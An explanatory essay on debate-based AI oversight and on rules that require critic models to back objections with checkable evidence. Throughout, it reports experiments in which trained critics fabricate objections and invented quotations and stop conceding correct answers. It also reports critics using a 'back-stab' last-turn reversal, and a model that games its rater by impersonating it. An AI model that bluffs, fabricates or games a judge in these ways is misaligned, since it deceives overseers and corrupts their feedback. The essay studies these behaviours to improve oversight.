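# Evidence requirements for critic models in debate-based AI oversight

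## Critics, judges and the case for demanding evidence

Debate-based oversight is a set of methods for supervising an AI model whose work the supervisor cannot reliably check alone. One model answers a question, a second model looks for faults in the answer, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads both and decides whether the answer is right. The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a proposal written at OpenAI. The second model sometimes objects to faultless answers. A possible remedy is to require it to support each objection with something checkable, such as a quotation, a failing test or the number of the faulty step.

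### Why the supervisor needs help

Developers train language models partly through reward. The model produces an answer, a rater scores it, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the rater is a person or a model trained to imitate people's ratings. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), it is another language model. Both methods work only as well as the rater can tell good answers from bad ones.

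Human raters were already struggling to find bugs in code in 2024. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed programs into which other contractors had inserted subtle bugs. The reviewers spent about fifty minutes on each program and caught far fewer of the bugs than OpenAI's models did. The volume of code has since added to the difficulty. By October 2025, OpenAI's automatic code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

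Training with a rater that misses errors also teaches the model to exploit the misses, which researchers call reward hacking. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google model on competition-style mathematics with a weaker model as the only rater. The reward kept climbing while the share of correct answers fell. Among other tricks, the model learned to insert comments that impersonated the rater, and 30% of the way through training it did so in about 90% of its answers. The general problem of giving accurate feedback to a more capable model is called scalable oversight.

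### Who does what

The proposer is the model that gives the answer, and the critic is the model that examines it. Many papers call them Alice and Bob. In a debate, the two argue before the judge. Protocols differ in what they allow the critic to do. Experimenters up to 2024 often assigned the sides, so one debater had to defend an answer known to be wrong. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a newer proposer-critic format, in which the proposer writes its own solution and the critic is free to agree with it. A concession is a critic's statement that it finds no material fault. The word "debate" also covers a different practice, in which several models discuss a question and then vote, with no separate judge.

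In one-shot critique, the shortest version, the critic receives a question and an answer and returns a list of faults, and nobody replies. McAleese and colleagues' critic worked this way, attaching each comment to a quoted passage of the answer. Leaving out further rounds may make little difference, at least when the aim is a single verdict. Elasky and colleagues removed the later rounds of argument from their debates and found no measurable change in the judge's performance.

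To find out whether a critic helps, researchers need a comparison without one. They can use consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer and a judge decides whether to believe it. In some versions, the judge may ask questions. Julian Michael, in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, describes consultancy as the stand-in for RLHF. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that anyone deciding whether to accept a chatbot's answer is in roughly the judge's position.

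The classic form of consultancy makes the model argue for the wrong answer half the time, so it is an easy baseline to beat. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also tested open consultancy, which lets the model argue for the answer it prefers. They found that judges were about equally convinced whether the model chose the right answer or the wrong one. In debates where one side chose its answer the same way, judges were much less likely to accept a wrong choice, but also slightly less likely to accept a right one.

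### A verdict used once and a verdict used as a reward

Someone can run a debate once, read the verdict and act on it. Machine-learning researchers call this inference-time use, because the models do not change. The 2018 proposal instead uses debate to train the models. The verdict is a reward, and over a very large number of games the debaters gradually learn whatever behavior wins. Irving and colleagues wrote that after training, it suffices to stop once the agents have stated their answers, without holding the debate.

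In the 2026 experiments at Google DeepMind, the judge stayed fixed during training and voted eight times on each exchange. The proposer's reward was the fraction of votes it received, and the critic's was the remainder, so a six-to-two vote for the proposer gave rewards of 0.75 and 0.25. A single model played both roles and learned from both. With the critic, the model's accuracy on unseen problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when the experimenters rewarded it directly for matching the known answers. The gain at the peak was small, but more importantly, accuracy then held up with the critic, whereas it declined without one.

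Most earlier experiments had tested debate only at inference time, which the 2024 paper acknowledged was a proxy for its usefulness in training. I expect it to be a poor proxy for how critics behave in training, and there is some direct evidence for this.

A critic used without further training follows its prompt and earlier training, but during training it learns to do what earns reward. Kenton and colleagues told their 2026 critic to confirm correct solutions. It often did so early in training, but by the end it rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

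### The claim that lies are harder to defend

The central claim of the 2018 proposal is that, in the debate game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." In its example, Alice and Bob debate where a traveller should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge does not need to know about the passport or the faster service beforehand, because each debater has a reason to bring up what the other left out. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both sides is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. A result from complexity theory supports the claim for ideal players.

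Irving and colleagues called the claim empirical and listed reasons to doubt it, including that people may simply keep their existing beliefs. In their one experiment, two programs argued over which digit a hidden image showed, revealing one pixel at a time to a judge that saw nothing else. The judge was 59.4% accurate with six random pixels and 88.9% accurate with six chosen by the debaters. This result depended heavily on the evidence, because the debaters could pick misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel's value. A debate in ordinary language has no such guarantee unless someone adds it.

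A critic's objection can be a lie, just as the original claim can. In a one-shot critique, or a debate that ends with the critic's turn, nobody gets to respond to the objection, so the judge has to refute a false one alone.

How much hangs on the 2018 claim becomes clear in Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for instance by reporting false results. The argument has four parts:

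1. Training has made the agent good at the debate game.
2. An agent that is good at the game gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training keeps that fraction small after deployment.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The second part adds a number to the 2018 claim. If it fails because some false arguments are too hard to refute, the first part is no longer reassuring, since an agent that has become very good at the game has become very good at winning with false arguments. Buhl and colleagues therefore list the absence of such arguments among their key assumptions, along with human judgments that reliably favour correct answers and some assurance that the agent is not holding back during training. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong case along these lines. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute,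 goes further in its research agenda, stating that current theory predicts debate will not settle into approximate honesty, because in some debate games honesty is intractably harder than deception.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) points out that a game can reward honesty without producing it, because training may be unable to find the winning honest strategy. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, saw a similar problem in prover-estimator games, where one model breaks an argument into smaller claims and the other assigns them probabilities. This is the type of debate that Buhl and colleagues had in mind. Guan and Hou's agents drifted into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses or conveyed no information.

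### One bug, two objections

A case from Elasky and colleagues' transcripts shows what evidence can add. The task is a programming puzzle about blocking points on a grid that takes a whole number n as input. The proposer's program sets m to 1, doubles m while m is less than n, and prints four times m.

A critic might write only, "This program mishandles edge cases," and be right. But the same criticism could be made of almost any program, including a correct one, so a judge who could not have solved the puzzle has no way to tell whether it is true. The judge can either work through the whole problem or rely on how confident the critic sounds.

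Suppose the critic now adds an input, n = 0. The judge can follow the program in a few seconds. The program sets m to 1, skips the doubling because 1 is not smaller than 0, and prints 4. The right answer is 1, because only the point at the centre needs blocking. A computer can confirm what the program prints, but somebody still has to read the puzzle to confirm what it should have printed. That is far less work than solving the puzzle for every n.

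The real critic named n = 0 but misreported the program's output as 0. Running the program would have shown its actual output, so the critic's mistake would not have mattered to anyone who ran it. That is a large part of the appeal of this kind of evidence. The real judge did not trace the program, credited it with a special case for zero that it does not contain, and passed it.

The input n = 0 is a witness, an item attached to an objection that lets a checker test the objection within a fixed budget. An evidence rule specifies what witness an objection needs, who checks it, and what happens if the check fails.

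### Two ways for a critic to be wrong

A critic can raise a false objection to a correct answer or miss a fault in a wrong one. Elasky and colleagues' transcripts contain both errors. In one, the critic traced a correct program by hand, left out a step that updates a counter, and concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. When the proposer pointed out the missing step, the critic repeated the same trace. In another, the critic called a wrong answer of 300 "logically sound" on a mathematics problem about handing out candy to 25 students. A false objection may be an honest mistake, but a false objection or a trivial complaint counts as manufactured when the critic raises it because it is rewarded for objecting.

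Which error does more harm depends on how the critic is used. Elasky and colleagues argue that approving a wrong answer is worse in training, because it teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. Trębacz and colleagues also accept over-sensitive checkers during training. But they let the reviewer that OpenAI gives to programmers miss some bugs, reasoning that people stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. By their criterion, a comment is worth making only if the expected benefit of catching a real bug exceeds the effort of checking the comment plus the expected harm of a false alarm. A witness reduces the effort of checking, so it can justify a comment that would otherwise not be worth making.

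Several measures summarise the two errors. Suppose a critic reads 100 programs, 20 of them faulty, and objects to 24 programs, 16 faulty and 8 correct.

| Measure | Meaning | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| False objection rate | Share of correct answers that draw an objection | 8/80 = 0.10 |
| Recall | Share of faulty answers that draw an objection | 16/20 = 0.80 |
| Precision | Share of objections that land on a faulty answer | 16/24 = 0.67 |
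| Macro-F1 | F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, computed separately for faulty and correct answers and then averaged | 0.83 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) | Correlation between verdicts and the truth, from −1 (always wrong) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (always right) | 0.66 |

Writing TP and TN for the faulty and correct programs that the critic classifies rightly, FP for its false objections and FN for its missed faults, the last measure is

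MCC = (TP·TN − FP·FN) / √[(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)].

Researchers apply the same measures to judges. They prefer macro-F1 and MCC to plain accuracy because always giving the more common verdict can produce high accuracy. A critic that never objected to any of these programs would be right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.44. All five measures score only the verdict, so a critic that rejects a faulty program because of a nonexistent bug gets full credit. Only checking its evidence would reveal the mistake.

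An evidence rule should reduce false objections, since a critic cannot easily produce a failing input for a program that works. But it might also silence a critic that has noticed something wrong and cannot yet prove it. If that critic concedes, the result is premature convergence, in which the two models agree before anyone has examined the available reasons for and against. An assessment of any evidence rule should therefore consider whether it stops false objections and whether it prevents or encourages premature convergence.

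## How critics come to make up objections

When the critic's reward is the share of the judge's votes that the proposer fails to win, the critic earns almost nothing by conceding that an answer is correct. Suppose the critic in Kenton and colleagues' experiment concedes to a correct answer and all eight of the judge's votes go to the proposer. The critic earns 0. If it instead raises a baseless complaint and one vote changes, it earns 0.125, even though it still loses the debate.

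The same comparison holds for any judge. If a judge votes against a correct answer with probability c after a concession and b after a bluff, the critic's expected reward is c for conceding and b for bluffing. Bluffing therefore has the higher expected reward whenever b is larger than c. For example, if a judge votes against correct answers 3% of the time after concessions and 10% of the time after bluffs, it rejects nine bluffs in ten, but the expected reward for bluffing is still more than three times that for conceding.

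Training amplifies this small difference. For a given solution, the algorithm samples several critiques, collects the judge's votes on each, and adjusts the model to make the higher-scoring critiques more likely. If objections score slightly better than concessions, concessions gradually disappear. The model does not have to plan a deception for this to happen. Objecting is also rewarded when the answer is wrong, so a critic can score well by objecting to everything, without learning to tell right answers from wrong ones.

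### The Google DeepMind experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a demanding school contest. The judge, a smaller model called Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, solved 66.7% of the problems held back for testing on its own. The trained model started slightly below that score and soon passed it. Both players could reason privately before writing, but the judge saw only what they wrote for it. The critic wrote once, after the solution, and nobody replied to it.

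At the peak, adding the critic closed about 45% of the accuracy gap between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers. The results pool four training runs with the critic and three without it, but the result for the true answers comes from a single run. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

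The more useful result is that, with a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held up for much longer, and the judge continued to work through the solutions step by step. Without a critic, the correlation fell steadily, and the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

So the critic helped, but not by being honest. Its default instructions called it an "Honest Broker" whose first duty was to the truth. It was supposed to name the single error that changed the final answer, or confirm the solution if there was no such error. An alternative prompt told the critic never to suggest that a solution was correct. If it found no error, it should direct the judge to the part most worth checking. Critics trained with either prompt rarely conceded that a solution was correct.

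The critics had two main strategies. One was to point out steps that the proposer had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. The other was to complain about ambiguities in the problem, such as whether it meant real or complex numbers. These complaints rarely won a majority of the votes, but they sometimes won a few. Averaging eight votes was meant to make the reward less noisy, but it also gives critics some reward for objections that don't win a majority.

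Two transcripts from the second half of training show how similar a real objection and a bluff can look. In one, the proposer calculated the minimum of an expression at a value the variables could never reach. The critic pointed this out in a short paragraph, and the judge correctly rejected the solution. In the other, the proposer had to find every x for which three logarithmic expressions form a geometric sequence. It correctly answered 64 and 1/4, checked both, and ruled out x = 1 separately. The critic replied that the proposer had contradicted itself when applying the condition for a geometric sequence and had not shown that there were no other solutions. Neither complaint was valid, because the condition reduces to a quadratic equation with exactly two roots. The judge worked this out and accepted the answer.

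In both critiques, the critic claims to have found a "single, outcome-changing error", a phrase taken from its instructions. The critic kept using the honesty prompt's wording after it had stopped following the part about confirming correct solutions.

### Invented quotations and a weaker judge

The bluffs became cruder when Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge. They turned off its private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, so it was unlikely to solve the problems itself. The critic now relied mainly on bluffing, and the judge was easily swayed. The critic routinely attributed invented quotations to the proposer or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the question, often in bold type and capital letters. Nearly all of its valid objections were about copying mistakes.

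An invented quotation is about the easiest lie to expose, because the real text is on the same page. It can earn the critic reward only if the judge does not check it against that text. The reward formula was the same as before, so the critic seems to have adapted its dishonesty to what this judge would accept.

When the proposer was given a rebuttal, the weak judge's verdicts stayed more accurate, and the proposer was nearly as accurate as it had been with the normal judge and no rebuttal. In preliminary tests with the normal judge, a rebuttal brought no advantage. The proposer's rebuttals also used capitals and accused the critic of misconduct.

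Kenton and colleagues also told the proposer to give wrong answers and, in some runs with the weak judge, told the critic to argue for the wrong verdict. The proposer made deliberate mistakes at first, but soon learned in training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems. The critic invented arithmetic errors, and training did not correct this. The difference makes sense given the rewards, since a correct solution is usually easier to defend, while a critic facing one can win only by making false claims.

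### Teaching a critic to convince the judge of the truth

The critic might have bluffed because it could not tell which solutions were wrong. To test this, Kenton and colleagues held the proposer fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the true answers.

In one version, the critic acted as a judge and earned its reward by classifying solutions correctly. It learned this reasonably well, including on new problems. In the other version, it earned its reward when the usual judge reached the correct verdict, so it had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. Its reward rose slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too reluctant to change its mind, but Kenton and colleagues did not establish which.

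The rewards in the two versions measure different things, so the learning curves are not directly comparable. The first version shows that the model could learn to recognise wrong solutions. The second suggests that knowing whether a solution is correct is not enough for a critic to earn reward quickly through honest persuasion. A critic that always objects would do badly in the second version, because it would lose reward whenever it persuaded the judge to reject a correct answer, but the same policy works well from the start in the ordinary game.

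### Does it matter if the critic lies?

In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues defend using a critic that may lie. They compare it to a highly motivated defence attorney who makes the strongest possible case regardless of the facts. After training, developers would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The critic succeeds if its attacks push the proposer towards correct and clearly explained solutions, even if some of those attacks are false.

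This defence has two problems. First, the lies can overwhelm the judge, and the reward then no longer distinguishes good solutions from bad ones. Second, the critic is not really discarded, because a single model learned both roles in this experiment. Kenton and colleagues worry that rewarding a model for exploiting flaws in its training could teach it to cheat more generally. By the same reasoning, a model rewarded for fabricating quotations as a critic might become less honest as a proposer. Separate models would avoid this risk but need twice the memory.

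Kenton and colleagues are not satisfied with the critic's behaviour either. They describe many of its tactics as silly attempts to convince the judge, including demands that the judge reject a solution for its catastrophic, irrefutable flaw.

### Word limits

Kenton and colleagues first ran into difficulty in preliminary experiments that did not limit the length of critiques. The critiques grew much longer, the judge favoured the longer text, and the critic began to win on almost every problem. The proposer's accuracy then collapsed. They concluded that, with current models, debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge by default, unless something restricts the players.

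To fix this, they limited everything except the proposer's solution to 50, 100 or 150 words, with a penalty that grew with the excess. All three limits gave similar peak accuracy. At 150 words the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate, though the proposer's accuracy remained stable.

A word limit makes it harder to win by volume, but it does not penalize false objections more than true ones of the same length. An invented quotation easily fits into fifty words, but Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the limit could prevent a critic from properly explaining a subtle error in a long proof. The critic could still look for errors at length because its private reasoning had no word limit, but it had to compress whatever it found.

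### A harsh critic and an improving proposer

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which the critic increasingly exploited the judge during training. That experiment used the harder problems from MATH, a standard set of competition questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open-weight model with 30 billion parameters, played both the proposer and the critic. The judge was either the same model or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. The debate had a short and a long version, and the critic spoke last in both. In the short version, the critic replied once to the proposer's solution. In the long version, the proposer answered that critique and the critic spoke again.

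In the long debates, the critic learned to condemn every solution in strong language, repeatedly calling it incomplete or insufficient as a proof. The researchers called these objections "spurious critiques". After about fifty training steps, the share of correct solutions that the Llama judge rejected rose sharply. The Qwen judge, which had classified solutions almost perfectly at the start, also came to reject more correct solutions, but the increase was slower and smaller.

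The critic also learned what the researchers called the "back-stab" strategy. It wrote in its first turn that the solution appeared correct, so the proposer had no objection to answer in its rebuttal. The critic then declared the solution incorrect in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond. A concession in the middle of a debate is therefore not necessarily honest, and a protocol that rewarded early agreement might encourage this strategy.

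The proposer's accuracy still continued to rise. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate ended up between training with the judge alone and training on the true answers. With the Qwen judge, the methods were hard to tell apart. These results come from a single random seed, so the ranking is tentative.

A proposer can learn from a judge that increasingly rejects its correct answers, because the proposer learns from differences between rewards, and correct answers can still earn more than wrong ones. The following numbers are hypothetical.

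| State of the critic | Judge accepts a correct answer | Judge accepts a wrong answer | Advantage of being correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Still concedes often | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Condemns everything | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Wins every debate | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the second row, the judge rejects most correct answers, but the proposer still has a good incentive to be correct, which it lacks in the third row. This difference would explain how invented objections could be compatible with improvement in one experiment and accompany a collapse in another. It also means rising accuracy is poor evidence that critiques are honest.

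The judge may have held up so much better at Google DeepMind because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, their problems were harder for their models. Both players still had mathematics to learn, whereas the Qwen model in the concurrent experiment could already solve most of its problems. That experiment had to handicap the model by capping its reasoning at 768 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model processes. The length of the critic's turns may also matter, since the Qwen critic could use up to 768 tokens per turn, or several hundred words, while the Google critic could use at most 150 words. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to isolate the cause.

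### False objections from critics that nobody trained to win

Some false objections arise without training. Arcadia Alignment, a group that does empirical research on debate, studied critics in 2026 without training them. It imitated training with best-of-N selection, which takes less compute. In this method, a model writes many responses and the experimenter favours those with the highest scores.

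For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. A weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, read each pair and gave a probability that the solution was correct. For the critic, the best critique was the one that left the solution with the lowest probability. If someone draws n critiques at random from a pool of N, with replacement, and keeps the best, then the chance of keeping the critique of rank i (where rank N is the best) is

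P(i) = (i/N)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/N)ⁿ.

When critiques are drawn from a pool of 50, the most damaging one has a 2% chance of being selected in a single draw and an 18% chance in ten. The experimenter can change the number of draws, n, separately for the proposer and the critic to see how much each contributes.

The judge generally selected more accurate solutions with an ordinary critic than alone. Selecting the most damaging critiques added almost nothing on any of the three kinds of task (programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs). A follow-up analysis posted with the study found that averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques generally helped more. The main experiments covered only 28 questions, and the estimates became noisier with stronger selection, so a small benefit from selecting damaging critiques could have gone unnoticed.

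This appears to conflict with Kenton and colleagues, who found in preliminary tests that a critic that did not learn alongside the proposer was no better than no critic. But selection is limited to what the model already writes, while a proposer in a long training run can discover new ways to exploit a fixed critic. Ten draws from a pool of 50 may never reveal them. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges that its method may not push the proposer hard enough for a better critic to matter.

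The critics in Arcadia Alignment's experiment made false objections because they had to start listing flaws before they had found any. The experimenters had turned off private reasoning to save money, and the prompt forbade the critics to concede. A critic would often list several supposed flaws, conclude partway through its text that they were not flaws, and only then reach a real one. Arcadia Alignment suggests that by then the judge would be very suspicious of anything the critic said.

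In one critique of a faulty program, the critic presents a "concrete failing case", works through the numbers, and concludes that the program's result is correct for that case. The critic then asserts that the program would fail on some larger case, without giving one. Even the most damaging critiques of this program contained no working counterexample, and selecting for these critiques made the results worse.

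In another example, a program is meant to calculate how many steps a random walk needs, on average, to visit every point of a tree with N arms of length M. It uses the incorrect formula N·M·(N·M + N − 1). In one critique, the critic tried N = 2 and M = 1 and calculated 6 steps, which is also what the formula gives. The critic called the match accidental and still claimed that the formula was wrong. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct. In a second critique, the critic used the same input but calculated 4 steps, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

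The correct number is 5: one step to the first tip, one step back to the centre, and an average of three more to reach the other tip. So the input does break the program, but both critics miscalculated the correct output. The successful critic's error helped its case more than the other's did, and selecting critiques by the judge's score would favour its critique whether or not the arithmetic was right.

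### CriticGPT's hallucinated bugs

Invented faults were already a problem in 2024, when McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to review code. Its reward came from a model trained to predict how human contractors would rate the critiques, not from winning an argument. The contractors had instructions to favour accurate, concise critiques without nitpicks. CriticGPT still invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than human reviewers did, though less often than ChatGPT, which had no special training as a critic. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's comments made these mistakes less often than the model alone but more often than unaided people.

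CriticGPT had to attach each comment to a quotation from the code. This told the reader where to look, but a real line can carry an imaginary bug. The search procedure that McAleese and colleagues used may even have encouraged such comments. It made the model begin a new quotation whether or not there was anything left to criticise, and then chose among 28 critiques by adding their predicted rating to a bonus for each quoted passage:

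score = predicted rating + bonus × number of quoted passages.

A larger bonus produced longer critiques that caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance, but they did not know what setting would be best for training other models. The Google critic still made up objections two years later, so stronger models have not eliminated the problem. Training the Google critic to win increased invention, whereas McAleese and colleagues had reduced it by rewarding critiques that people rated as accurate.

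However, a critic that objects to an answer marked as correct is sometimes right. McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers that a contractor had rated "flawless". When it reported a problem, a second contractor who saw the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second contractors gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The critiques' persuasiveness could explain some of the difference, but some of the original ratings were probably wrong. Counting false objections therefore requires more reliable labels than these ratings.

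### Telling real faults from invented ones

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides such labels for long solutions to problems in subjects including medicine, mathematics, science, programming and the constructed language Lojban. Experts have either confirmed that a solution is correct or recorded what is wrong with it. The part based on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, has 191 correct and 191 flawed solutions.

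In the first test, a critic classifies each solution as correct or flawed. In the second, which covers only flawed solutions, another model compares the fault the critic named with the one the expert recorded. Any objection to a correct solution is false, but a critic can also correctly call a solution flawed and name the wrong fault.

Models often did worse on the second test. On the science questions, GPT-4o classified solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 and o3-mini, but was worse at identifying the actual errors. The best model on these questions named the right error in 69% of the flawed solutions. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are weak evidence about the best critics available now. But the second test is necessary because a model can classify solutions well and still be worse at identifying their errors.

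The hardest part of the collection asks models to review explanations of whether a program is correct. Recchia and colleagues picked out explanations that reach the right verdict but fail to identify the program's actual errors. The best model correctly described what was wrong with such an explanation only 40% of the time, and a human expert did so 26% of the time. A judge in a debate has the same problem when a critic condemns a wrong answer for an invented reason, because the correct verdict gives the judge little cause to doubt the reason.

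The labels also have limits. When Recchia and colleagues showed o3 both the correct and the flawed versions of the science solutions, its account of the first error matched the expert's only 79% of the time. Some disagreements reflect different ways of locating or describing an error, so a mismatch does not prove that a critic made something up. People and models also introduced many of the flaws deliberately, and these may differ from the mistakes of a proposer trained in debate. Still, testing a critic on the collection at several points during training would show whether it increasingly wins by finding real faults or by inventing them, which cannot be determined from the proposer's accuracy.

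### Training pressure, inability or the last word

Having the last word matters, but it is probably not the main reason that critics make things up. The researchers who ran the concurrent experiment partly blamed it for the spurious critiques, but both of their protocols gave the critic the last word, so they could not separate its effect from that of the reward. Kenton and colleagues' experiments with the weak judge allow a better comparison. When the proposer could reply to the critique, the judge became more reliable, but the critic bluffed and made false accusations much as before.

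The critic also has the advantage of seeing the solution before it writes, which a rebuttal does not remove. It can look for the complaint that will be most effective against that particular text, while the proposer has to prepare for every possible complaint. This makes it easier to bluff, but also to find real faults.

Untrained critics make many of their false objections because they lack ability. Arcadia Alignment's critics, which had no chance to think and were not allowed to agree, miscalculated and claimed flaws that they withdrew a sentence later. CriticGPT invented bugs even though its reward favoured accuracy. But lack of ability alone would not bias critics so heavily towards objecting, because untrained critics that are free to agree err mostly by approving wrong answers.

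The best evidence that the reward plays a role is how the critics changed during training. The Google critic stopped conceding although its instructions had not changed. It probably did not become worse at recognising correct solutions, because the same kind of model learned to classify solutions when rewarded for it. A similar shift occurred in the concurrent experiment, which used different models and a different judge. The evidence is still limited to competition mathematics and a few training runs, and much of what is known about the critics' tactics comes from reading transcripts rather than counting false objections.

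The two causes also work together. A critic first raises false objections by mistake, and training then reinforces the ones that persuade the judge. More capable critics should make fewer mistakes, but they will not bluff less if training still rewards bluffing, and they may become better at it.

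## What an evidence rule contains and what strictness costs

An evidence rule requires an objection to pass a check before the critic is rewarded for it. Four choices affect how far the rule deters the kind of bluffing that Kenton and colleagues observed, and how many true objections it suppresses: the form of the witness, the checker and its budget, the burden of proof, and the consequence of failing the check.

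### The parts of a rule

One rule in *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) has all four parts. A model that checks reviewers' criticisms may declare one refuted only if it quotes at least eight consecutive words from the paper under review, and a program downgrades the verdict if the quotation is not in that paper. The quotation is the witness, the program is the checker, the model bears the burden of proof, and the downgrade is the consequence.

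The form of the witness limits what a checker can establish. Finding the eight words proves that they are in the paper, but not that they answer the criticism.

The checker's budget may be a number of minutes, words or program runs. If it were unlimited, the checker could often work through the whole problem and would hardly need a critic. A small budget requires the critic to find a short witness, and some real faults do not have one.

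The burden of proof decides the outcome when the check is inconclusive. If the critic bears it, any objection that nobody can confirm is rejected, even if it is true. If the proposer bears it, the objection stands until somebody refutes it, which favours vague objections because they are hard to refute.

When an objection fails the check, the designer can drop it, mark it down or penalise the critic. Dropping it protects the judge but leaves the critic no worse off than if it had conceded, so the critic loses nothing by submitting many objections. If a checker catches 90% of false objections and the checks are independent, a critic that submits ten false objections has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, chance of getting at least one through. If the designer marks the objection down, the judge still sees it, with a warning or a lower weight, so the effect depends on the judge. A penalty gives the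 critic less than it would have earned by conceding.

### A definition from mathematics

Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, define a critique in these terms. Their aim was to rank models on mathematics that people can no longer grade as a whole. Given a question q and an answer a, a critique is a claim c together with a witness w. A verifier V, which may be a person or a model, has a budget B and tests the witness:

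Check_V(w; q, a, B) ∈ {upheld, rejected, unresolved}.

The critique is valid if the verifier upholds the witness. The definition requires a sound verifier, one that never upholds an invalid witness, so an upheld witness of an error proves that the answer is wrong. If no critic produces a valid witness, the answer has only survived these critics, with this verifier and budget. Marro and colleagues call such an answer critique-resilient and use this property in place of correctness.

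Their critics can make three types of claim.

| Claim | What the critic alleges | Possible witness | If upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorrectness | The answer contains a specific error | A counterexample, a failing test or a contradiction | The critic wins |
| Ill-posedness | The question is inconsistent, or so ambiguous or underspecified that the answer changes | Two incompatible readings of the question | The question does not count |
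| Obscurity | Nobody can verify the answer within the budget because important steps are missing or unclear | A major claim without a justification, or an undefined symbol | The critic wins |

An obscurity claim moves part of the burden of proof to the proposer, because the critic has to show a gap but not that it contains anything false. Whether the claim is valid also depends on how much time the verifier has, since a verifier with an hour might fill a gap that one with five minutes could not.

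Two of these types cover the Google critic's frequent complaints about skipped steps and ambiguous questions. Under Marro and colleagues' rules, a complaint about ambiguity cannot win the point, because ill-posed questions are removed from the scoring. A complaint about skipped steps can still win, which may be useful if it makes proposers explain their reasoning, but it also rewards critics for asking for more detail than the verifier needs.

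### How often the objections held up

Marro and colleagues tested the definition on eight models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2. Each model wrote one question, with its own answer, in each of 44 areas of mathematics, and the other seven models tried to answer it. A question counted only if the answer supplied with it had survived criticism from all the other models, which left 1,897 of the 2,464 attempts. The models produced an answer in 1,819 of these, and the model that wrote the question then either accepted or objected to that answer.

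The authors accepted 1,201 answers and objected to 618. After a debate of up to five turns a side, a panel of the models not involved in the dispute voted on each objection. Unanimous verdicts stood, and people with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics or computer science decided the rest. The panel upheld 566 objections and rejected 10.

These critics had several advantages over a critic in debate training. They could accept an answer, they had written the question themselves, they could revise each critique up to five times before submitting it, and nobody was training them to win. The low number of rejected objections is therefore weak evidence of how well the rule would work under training pressure.

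The panel's instructions also had to cover cases that the definition leaves open:

- If the critic is right only about a trivial matter, such as inconsistent notation, the objection fails.
- If the answer is wrong but the critic has misidentified the error, the objection fails.
- If the critic makes several claims and some are false, the objection succeeds as long as one of them identifies a material error.

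The second instruction is strict because it lets a faulty answer win. It also gives a critic no credit for condemning a wrong answer for an invented reason. The third is lenient because a critic with one good point can add false ones without penalty. Marro and colleagues allowed the panel to reject critiques with too many claims, but saw no such critiques.

One dispute shows why the judges had to be unanimous. In an answer about operators on a Hilbert space, the proposer called the Hilbert–Schmidt norm the trace norm, which is a different quantity. The critic pointed this out, and the proposer admitted it. Five of the six judges upheld the objection. GPT-3.5, the sixth judge, ruled for the proposer because the proposer had acknowledged its mistakes, although under the instructions an admission confirms the critic's claim.

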